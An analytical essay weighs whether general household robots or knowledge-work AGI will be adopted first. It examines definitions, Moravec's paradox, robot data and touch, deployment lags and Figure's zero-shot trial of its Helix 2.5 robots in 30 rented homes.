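# Household Robots or Artificial General Intelligence: Which Would Be Adopted First, and What Deployment Bottlenecks Imply for Timelines

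## What would count as AGI, a household robot, and adoption

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the tasks people can do, unlike a program that only plays chess. A general household robot is a machine that can do most ordinary household chores. Neither was in wide use at the end of 2026. The question of which one people will adopt first is about whether automation will reach desk work or manual work first. That order affects wages, economic growth and safety.

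Whether AGI or household robots would be adopted first depends heavily on how the terms are defined. Many older definitions of AGI include physical work, so by those definitions AGI cannot arrive before capable robots, whatever the evidence. Most current definitions leave physical work out, so AGI could arrive first. "Adopted" is also ambiguous, because the technology that engineers demonstrate first may take longer to reach most homes.

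### AGI with and without physical tasks

Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine tended to include physical tasks. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A 1997 definition quoted by the AI evaluation group METR was still much broader, covering AI that could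 stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

Google DeepMind's researchers took the narrower view in 2023, when they proposed grading AI systems on how well they perform a wide range of non-physical tasks. In their framework, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI's cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors, and it adds that its measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

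OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify whether the work of a plumber or a nurse counts. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to mean that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. That interpretation includes a great deal of physical work.

Some researchers object to calling a definition "general" when it covers only cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because it seems to exclude tasks such as locomotion. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "physical AGI", for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the world and can solve unfamiliar problems about as well as capable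 humans. The objection to the wording is fair, but separate names are the better remedy. Todd similarly lists AI that can do most remote work and AI that can do most important tasks, including robotic manipulation, as different milestones.

If the definition of AGI includes physical tasks, AGI cannot arrive before a capable household robot, because a system that can do almost everything people do, including manual work, can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some forecasting questions include physical tasks implicitly, such as one reproduced by Longterm Wiki that requires the AI to be able to assemble a model car. Adoption could still follow a different order from capability. The robot might be a single prototype that no household could afford, while office software built on the same AI spreads first.

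If the definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, AGI can come before household robots, though it won't necessarily. The most useful version for this comparison is knowledge-work AGI, meaning AI that can do about 90% of the jobs people can do at a computer, with no physical ability required. The threshold follows the blogger Scott Alexander, who defined AGI in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Steering a robot by remote control is also a job at a computer, so a 100% threshold would require AI to be able to do it, but a 90% threshold does not.

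Claims that AGI has arrived are of little use without a definition. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others require.

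AI could nonetheless do impressive work at a computer by December 2026. According to Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the best models had about a 50% chance of finishing METR software tasks that take a person more than ten hours. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be several times shorter. AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* how he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and write the paper. The design was cleverer than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and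 never cut anything. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, but his bar is lower than knowledge-work AGI because it covers most intellectual tasks at a computer and not most actual jobs, which involve much other work.

Home robots, by comparison, were only starting to reach customers in 2026. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* reported in August that some were for hire at $30 an hour and others were on sale for about $20,000.

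### What makes a household robot general

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and act on them. That definition includes robot vacuums, even the early models that used no AI, so "a robot in the home" is far too weak a standard. In 2015 Juniper Research forecast that more than one in ten American households would own a "consumer robot" by the end of the decade. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, asked what those robots would look like and what they would really do.

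A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030*, sets a much stricter standard. The robot must find its way around a variety of homes, including their stairs, pets and different floors. It must complete at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, care of indoor plants and care of pets. Its results must match or beat those of most people, though it may take up to five times as long. No more than 5% of attempts may involve an error that a person has to step in and fix. Independent reviews or case studies from real homes must confirm all of this. The criteria include no price limit, and traders disagreed in the comments about whether "satisfaction among users" implies that people can buy or lease the robot.

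Roughly, a general household robot is one machine that does most ordinary chores without a human operating it, in homes that weren't used to train it.

"One machine" rules out a collection of single-purpose devices. A robot vacuum moves around a home but does no manipulation. Most other chores require manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects. The machine does not have to be a humanoid with two arms and two legs, and could have a wheeled base if it can still get around the house.

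The condition about unfamiliar homes is the hardest to meet. A factory's owners can arrange the building around their robots and keep it that way, but a home changes constantly. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. They use the term "transfer" for the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed showed robots tuned to particular tasks in particular settings, and they advise assuming no transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it. A robot that does five chores perfectly in its maker's test kitchen therefore meets only part of the definition.

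### How a robot turns an instruction into a movement

A traditional industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. The robots that might do housework mostly rely on a robot foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots in particular tasks. In one common design, developers start with a network that has already learned from many images and texts and can connect the word "mug" with the look of a mug. They then train it on recordings of robots at work so that it also learns to produce movements.

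In use, the model takes in the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink". It outputs numbers that specify the next short stretch of movement, such as where the hand should go and whether the gripper should close. Separate, much faster control software converts those targets into motor commands and keeps the machine stable. The arm moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. If the mug slips, the next images show its new position, and the model can correct for that to the extent that its training covered anything similar.

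A longer job also needs planning. Grid Robotics describes three layers, for reasoning, skills and body control. In its example of fetching a red cup, the reasoning layer divides the request into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup, calls a skill for each step, and checks the result before starting the next. The grasping skill may return "success" while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A system that checks only the skill's signal would then move an empty hand to the table, while one that checks the image can look at the cup from another side and try a different grasp.

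A general-purpose language model can now serve as a robot's reasoning layer and sometimes control its arm too. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how Astra, which OpenAI did not design for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. AGI and household robots may therefore rely on the same model, so progress on one can count as progress on the other. But such systems are still weak at precise handling and contact with objects, as Grid Robotics notes, so the overlap is limited.

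Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. According to IEEE Spectrum, a person usually guides the robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and developers then train a network to imitate the recordings. This works even for messy jobs like pulling the corner of a towel until it lies flat, but it is slow. Fifty people spent twelve months collecting about 350 hours of robot activity for DROID, a well-known dataset. Operators also get little sense of the forces at the robot's wrists, which limits what they can teach it.

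Companies also use teleoperation to fill gaps in a finished product. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that owners of 1X's humanoid NEO can book a remote employee, who uses a virtual-reality headset to steer the robot through chores it cannot yet do alone. Such a machine may be well worth having, but these chores do not count towards a general household robot, because a human does the work.

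### Four stages, and the gap between ability and use

"First" can refer to at least four events: a first demonstration, a first sale, regular use by 10% of households or workplaces, and regular use by half. A first demonstration is credible evidence that one system meets the definition, and a first sale is when outside customers can pay for it. For regular use, households are the natural unit for the robot and workplaces are the natural unit for knowledge-work AGI.

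These events can be far apart in time. According to the Hindustan Times article, making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. One commenter on the Manifold question imagined a single working robot that sits in a laboratory and costs $1 million to run. Software also has a gap between demonstration and sale, though usually a shorter one. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. An internal model produced the proof, and that model was more capable than the Astra that customers could use.

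| Stage | How the robot could be first | How knowledge-work AGI could be first |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A costly prototype passes trials in unfamiliar homes while AI still fails at long office projects | AI can do nearly every computer job while robots still need training for each home |
| First sale | A robot maker sells to a few rich buyers while AI developers keep their best models in-house | Developers open access at once; the robot maker has yet to build a production line |
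| Use by 10% | Households rent robots while employers and regulators hold AI back | Workplaces run the AI on computers they already own |
| Use by half | Robots become cheap while legal limits on AI persist in many workplaces | Robots remain too expensive or too scarce for the typical household |

Different technologies could lead in different rows. Robots could reach the first stage before AGI, with a single prototype, but reach the other three after it because the maker could not build enough copies. Someone who says "robots first" and means in a laboratory may not disagree at all with someone who says "AGI first" and means in half of all workplaces.

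The diffusion gap is the time between a technology being able to do a job and its doing a large share of that job in practice. Alexander's version for knowledge work starts when AI could do 90% of the jobs and ends when it does half of them. In that time, the AI has to be released, spread through society, clear regulatory hurdles, and be fitted and trained for each use. Alexander compares it to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most. AGI might spread faster because it could do much of the installation work itself, whereas companies adopting computers had to hire specialists. The main reason Alexander gives for expecting a longer gap is regulation.

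His end point is stricter than regular use by half of workplaces. An accountancy firm where every partner consults an AI each morning is a regular user, even if people still do nine-tenths of the work. A household whose robot folds one basket of laundry a week has adopted it by the same loose standard. Surveys of use will therefore tend to show adoption of both technologies well before the diffusion gap closes.

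The gap between capability and adoption also differs for AI and robots. Developers can copy software almost instantly, but each robot has to be built in a factory from physical components, as Denain and Rivière stress in their work on how fast robot production could grow. Even if robots became capable overnight, production would need time to catch up. AI also needs computing capacity, but customers usually already have a computer they can use it on.

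## Theoretical arguments about which should come first

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox and often cite it as a reason to expect machines to do office work before housework.

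### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make brains extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". The argument for AGI first is that skills are harder to engineer when evolution has refined them for longer. Housework relies mostly on old skills and office work on recent ones, so office work should be automated first.

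*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for Epoch AI, gives a more careful version. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, about as many as one high-end AI chip. By age 30, or about a billion seconds, that adds up to between 10^23 and 10^25 calculations. Leading AI systems already use more than that in training, and they learn from far more data than any person sees. So where people are still better, the brain must have better ways of learning.

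The genome holds only about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore can't have encoded skills in the brain directly, but it could have improved how the brain learns them. Erdil expects the improvement to be largest for skills that are old and important to survival.

As a rough test, the less people differ in a skill, the more evolution has probably optimised it. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but most adults are about equally good at picking up a cup. Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, research and programming before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. That order has held so far. In 2026 AI produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, while owners of the NEO humanoid still needed remote operators for some chores.

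The best reply to this argument is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox as a general rule. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that a test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The apparent pattern could come entirely from this selection. I think this is a good objection to the general rule, but it matters less here, because comparing office work with housework doesn't require a sample of every possible task.

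Counterexamples are a bigger problem for the evolutionary explanation. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects. The engineer Sangbae Kim told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff*, 2026) that learning by trial and error had also solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, once robots had springy motors that could withstand the mistakes. Sight and walking are both much older than tool use, so they should have taken longer to solve if evolutionary age determined difficulty.

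The conditions for learning explain the pattern better. Grid Robotics lists four that programming meets: the AI can read and change its surroundings directly, software can check the results, training data are abundant, and developers can easily copy and reset the environment. Washing a greasy pan meets none of the four very well, but walking meets the last because simulators reproduce it well. With thousands of simulated copies practising in parallel, a four-legged robot can learn to cross uneven ground in about twenty minutes.

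This explanation still favours AGI, but by less, because a lot of office work fails the same conditions. AI can't get immediate, clear feedback on millions of legal arguments as it can on millions of chess games. It also does much worse when it has to use a computer through its screen instead of through code. In 2025 measurements that Grid Robotics cites, the screen-based tasks AI could handle were only a fortieth to a hundredth as long as the software and reasoning tasks it could handle, though both lengths were growing at similar rates. Knowledge-work AGI also has to do a lot of management and negotiation, so success in mathematics and programming isn't enough to predict when it will arrive.

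### The robot data gap

Roboticists have argued about data more than any other condition. Goldberg (2025) quantified the data shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines.

A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large AI model. As a check, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would read about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots need different data, which pairs video with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest teleoperated dataset in 2025 held about one year of this data, which many people and robots together had recorded in a little under a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

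The argument for AGI first is that a general robot needs about as much data as a chatbot, but people can collect robot data only slowly, so general robots will arrive long after fluent chatbots. Goldberg doesn't offer the 100,000-year figure as a forecast, and it holds only if collection never speeds up. If annual collection started at one year of data and doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. If annual collection grew tenfold every year instead, the total would pass that mark in the sixth year.

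Simulation and video of people might also replace much of the robot data, though Goldberg doubts that either will. Simulation works for flying and walking, but gripping depends on tiny deformations and changing friction, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

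Newer evidence supports part of that scepticism. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys research up to early November 2026. In one project, EgoScale, a robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as developers increased the first-person human video in its training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The developers then adapted the system with about 50 hours of closely matched human recordings and only four hours of robot data.

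But the kind of recording matters a lot. Liber-0's developers reported that 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves were more useful than two million hours of web video, although they published this on a company blog without their code. Robot data was also still necessary. The UniDex project had almost no success without it, and the DexWild project did worse with a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data than with 2:1.

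According to press reports, the largest collection of data from wearable devices, by the company Generalist, exceeds 500,000 hours. That is about 57 years, far more than the one year Goldberg started from but less than a thousandth of 100,000 years.

I don't think robots need to close the whole gap, because they can use much of what language models have learned. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the movements of simulated robot arms without any robot-specific fine-tuning. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts across 42 tasks, while the best of the 40 specially trained systems on the public leaderboard managed 19.3%. Astra had an advantage because it received written descriptions of the tasks that the other systems did not. On tasks needing precision, it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with about 17% for the runner-up.

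A robot can therefore learn about mugs and instructions from text and pictures, but it lacks experience of physical contact. Goldberg's figure doesn't measure how much of that experience it needs.

### Whether dexterity needs touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Rodney Brooks led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum.

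Brooks argues that a neural network that learns only from video of hands will not become dexterous, because human dexterity depends on touch. In machine learning's earlier successes, networks learned speech, images and text from signals that people already knew how to record and represent. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand it. People have no such tradition for touch, and can't yet capture, store and replay it in the same way.

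The evidence that people depend on touch is strong. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

The woman does still light the match, and a household robot that took four times as long as a person would be fast enough for the Manifold question described earlier, which allows five times as long. But the comparison is too favorable to the robot, because the woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

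Teleoperation is better evidence that some chores need little touch. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* reports that Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently controlled remotely by people. If operators can serve a drink while feeling very little through the controls, the robot's cameras and hands must supply enough information for that job, and the robot lacks the software to do it alone. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed testing robots on harder chores that any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

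Robots can sometimes use vision in place of touch. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine general-purpose AI models controlled a pair of real robot arms. One task was to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five stronger models consistently checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker models often let go of bowls they already held, and none succeeded in more than 25% of trials.

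Researchers have also begun to collect touch data since Brooks wrote. Pei describes a project, RealDexUMI, in which a robot hand with fingertip sensors succeeded in 88.75% of attempts on eight tasks, compared with 70% without touch. Another project, TouchScale, recorded 500 hours with gloves that have 880 touch sensors per hand. Both collections are small, and there is little evidence yet that skills learned with one kind of sensor work with another. Still, RealDexUMI's result suggests that robots without touch are less reliable at many tasks but not useless. Brooks is probably right about the most fiddly chores but too pessimistic about the rest.

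### Copying software and building machines

If AGI and a general household robot both passed their first credible tests on the same day, AGI should reach a tenth of workplaces before the robot reaches a tenth of homes, because developers can copy software but have to build each robot.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach large scale, though he accepts that hardware takes longer. Linux, the free operating system, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Companies have to reorganise their work around new software, and some prefer to wait and see how it works for others. A household that buys a robot has much less to reorganise. If businesses took two decades to hand half their work to AGI, robot makers could use that time to build factories, even with long lead times.

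Makers could also sell the hardware early. A robot that already does chores under remote control might become autonomous through a software update, without its owner having to wait for a factory to build a new one. This only helps if many households already own such robots, and few investors would pay for millions of them before the software worked. So I still expect AGI to have a lead in adoption because it is easier to copy, but ease of copying is no reason to expect AGI to be demonstrated first.

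### Housework may need less intelligence

The simplest argument that household robots will come first is that housework doesn't require anything like full human intelligence. A household robot has to do a few dozen chores that almost every adult can do, while an AGI for knowledge work has to master thousands of occupations. If the smaller set of abilities is easier to build, the robot should arrive first.

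The weak point is the assumption that intelligence is what robots lack. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to pick the game tile matching an opponent's play. Astra chose the right tile in a recorded episode but completed the task in none of its 50 attempts. The best specially trained system had far less general knowledge than Astra, yet it succeeded 90% of the time. So a robot can do a particular job well without AGI, and a very capable AI can still fail at it. The hard part is getting one machine to do many such jobs with new objects in unfamiliar rooms.

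Another argument is that a home robot can be useful even if it is slow and can do only a few tasks. Few people would mind if the laundry took three hours while they were at work. Slowness is much less of a problem in a home than in a factory, but a slow robot can still break things, and Grid Robotics stresses that a robot can't undo a physical error the way a programmer restores an earlier version of a file. According to Leet and colleagues, Zhang's team stopped testing Astra on real robot arms after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

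A narrow robot could also make money while collecting the data for a broader one. Goldberg recommends this approach, starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and the place stay much the same. Ambi's sorting machines handled over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which helped the company move on to stacking. The machines combine learned skills with conventional engineering so that they are reliable enough to sell before the learning is complete.

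I find this the most persuasive of the arguments for robots, but it is mainly a reason to expect them sooner, not to expect them to arrive before AGI. Office software is also useful long before it can do a whole job, and it has many more users to learn from. The argument also depends on what counts as a household robot, since a machine that only folds laundry may sell very well without being a general one.

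### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers have believed that a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent. If they are right, capable robots must arrive before AGI or at the same time. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to make an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, but he thought this was too difficult with the technology of the time.

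The usual argument is that words get their meaning from experience of the things they describe. A machine without a body has no such experience, so on this view it can only rearrange words and will fail at work that requires understanding.

Language models are strong evidence against this. Brooks, who has spent his career on embodied intelligence, concedes that they became fluent and could answer general questions without the real-world grounding that everyone had expected them to need. Astra fits the theory even less well, because it acquired general knowledge first and some skill with robot arms later.

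A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. AI as Normal Technology suggests that human reasoning may be inseparable from the older abilities of animal brains, in which case a machine couldn't learn "abstract" reasoning without them. AI still has trouble with spatial understanding. Grid Robotics cites a score of 59.8 on VSI-Bench, a test of this ability, for Astra at a low reasoning setting. People scored 79.2 on a subset of the questions. A weakness like this could matter for an architect's computer work but probably not for an accountant's, and a system can still count as knowledge-work AGI if it can't do a tenth of jobs.

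Even if AI needed physical experience, a laboratory could provide it using a few hundred robots, or perhaps a good simulator. The embodiment argument therefore gives little reason to expect household robots to be adopted before AGI.

### The AGI date plus a lag

The arguments so far treat AGI and robots as separate projects. But robotics research is largely done at a computer, so knowledge-work AGI could do much of it. That suggests a simple formula:

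**robot date = the earlier of (date on the present trend) and (AGI date + lag)**

The "date on the present trend" is when robots would arrive if AGI never helped. The lag is the time robots would still need once AGI started working on them. Each date must refer to a fixed stage of its technology. In the example below, the AGI date is when AGI is first credibly demonstrated, and the robot date is when 10% of households regularly use robots.

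Suppose the present trend leads to household robots in 2045, and AGI arrives in 2032. These dates and the durations in the table are invented, and for simplicity each kind of work starts only when the previous one ends.

| Work remaining in 2032 | Years without AGI | Years with AGI | What limits the saving |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Design and training methods | 4 | 1 | Experiments on real robots |
| Field testing | 4 | 2 | Wear, rare accidents and variety of homes |
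| Factories and suppliers | 5 | 4 | Construction, equipment and materials |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | |

With a lag of seven years, robots arrive in 2039, six years earlier than on the present trend. If AGI finished the design work instantly, they would arrive in 2038. Faster thinking can't make them arrive any earlier unless it also speeds up testing and construction. If the present trend instead led to robots in 2030, they would come before AGI and the lag wouldn't matter.

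The formula implies that robots come first only if they would arrive before AGI on the present trend. It also implies that robots can't trail AGI by more than the lag, so someone who expects AGI soon should usually expect robots fairly soon as well. This assumes that people use AGI for robotics, but regulators might restrict it, or its owners might find more profitable uses. The present trend is also hard to isolate, since roboticists already use AI that falls well short of AGI.

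Experiments from 2026 show that AI can already shorten parts of the lag. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to program a robot dog. Working alone, the model finished four tasks, such as connecting to the camera, in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams, which had help from an older Claude, had taken about three hours the year before. But Opus 4.7 couldn't control the dog well enough to nudge a beach ball back to its starting point.

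Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave AI agents real robot arms to experiment with. People first helped the agents build automatic ways to reset each task and check the result. The agents then read research papers, rewrote the training code and tested their ideas on the arms. They reached 99% success on jobs such as placing pins in 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counted as successful if the robot completed the job within eight retries.

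The physical world still slowed the agents down. All three solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on real robots. Using eight robots instead of one only cut the time for that task from about five hours to two. The robots also stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code. Faster AI would reduce that idle time, but not the time the arms need to move.

AI might also shorten the lag by controlling robots directly, without separate robotics research. Leet and colleagues found that the best score on their six tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend can't continue for long on this test, because the top models already scored 45% to 48% out of a possible 100%. The scores also reflect partial progress more than completed tasks. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, six succeeded with one bottle and none with both.

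Speed is a further obstacle. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated movement by a legged robot took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during these calls, which took more than two and three-quarter hours in total. Faster models, or pairing the model with quick, specialised controllers, could remove much of this delay. A first robot demonstration could then follow AGI very soon, but reaching 10% of homes would still require years of testing and factory construction.

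## Controlled trials of robots in unfamiliar homes

How long household robots would lag behind AGI depends partly on how much they can already do. Demonstration videos are poor evidence of this because a company can film many attempts and publish the best one. A controlled trial sets the chores and scoring in advance and counts failures. The most useful trials for household robots are zero-shot, meaning that the robot is tested in a place or with objects it was not trained on or adjusted for.

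### Thirty rented homes

Brett Adcock (2026), who runs the Californian humanoid maker Figure, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The robots ran on Helix 2.5, Figure's latest neural network. They had three chores, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules before it began:

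- **Living room:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold four towels so that the corners of each meet within about an inch, and put them in a basket, taking at most three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** bring both pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the duvet smooth, taking at most one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

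Trials were scored without partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Staff threw the toys over floors, sofas and tables and dropped the towels in any position, so the starting arrangement varied between trials.

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of the recordings that taught the robot its chores. It used an AI model to search for overlaps, and people reviewed the results. But the robot had already learned all three chores from recordings made elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it. Figure also prepared a separate version of the network for each chore and left it unchanged across all the homes.

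The company ran the whole test twice to measure the effect of pretraining, the broad training a network gets before it learns particular tasks. One set of networks learned only from the chore recordings. The other set had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Everything else was the same, and the scoring was blind. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

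| Chore | Successes without Index | Successes with Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Picking up the toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| **All three** | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the networks without Index, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

Toys had the lowest score even though they are easier to grasp than cloth, probably because the robot had to succeed with about 14 of them in a row. If each attempt was independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys corresponds to about a 94% chance of collecting each one.

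智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, which isn't especially slow. When it failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from a different angle. But it took more than five minutes to handle four towels.

### How far to trust the 56%

Chance alone creates only modest uncertainty. If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420), or about 5 percentage points either way. But they were not independent, because Figure ran about 14 in each home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table could spoil several of them. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. With 14 trials per home and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the margin grows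 to about 7 points, which is still far too small to explain the 48-point difference that Index made.

Bias is a bigger concern. Figure, which investors valued at $39 billion, chose the chores, rented the homes, ran the trials and published the results. A Chinese technology journalist who watched the videos remarks in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. In the video of the tidy living room, a person hands the robot the basket.

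The choice of chores probably matters more than the choice of homes. Figure wanted tasks that combine walking, two-handed work and both rigid and soft objects, and these three do. But toys, towels and bedding are hard to break, and none of the chores involves water, heat, food or glass, so a clumsy movement rarely has serious consequences. The success rate on these chores is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would wash dishes.

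The strict scoring works in the other direction, since it could understate how useful the robot was. A trial in which 13 of 14 toys reached the basket counts as a failure, just like one in which a person had to stop the robot for safety. Most households would be quite happy with the first robot but would return the second. Because the overall rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, it could also hide how often the robot was dangerous.

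Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Sunday's own system, ACT-2, had folded garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). As 极客公园 notes, each of those attempts involved a single garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all away. If the towels are independent, a 62% chance of finishing all four corresponds to about 89% per towel. Much of the gap comes from how the two tests defined success, though Sunday's robot still failed far less often.

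Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, went further and said the results prove Figure's method doesn't generalise at all. This follows only if "generalise" means working everywhere, every time. By any ordinary definition, the trial is good evidence of transfer, because the robot had some success in every one of the 30 homes. With the same chore recordings, it also succeeded almost seven times as often after training on Index. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

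In the trial, Helix 2.5 finished chores that take a person a few minutes about as often as the best AI models finished the ten-hour software tasks mentioned earlier. This rough comparison suggests that in 2026 AI was closer to doing a programmer's job than a cleaner's. It doesn't measure how many years robots are behind, because length isn't the main thing that makes a chore difficult.

### Where the ability to transfer came from

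In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots running the company's previous system, Helix 02, tidied a bedroom together in two minutes. But Helix 02 relied on recordings from the places where it would later work. Infobae reports that its successor, Helix 2.5, matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 network on the same task with half as much task data, in homes it had never entered.

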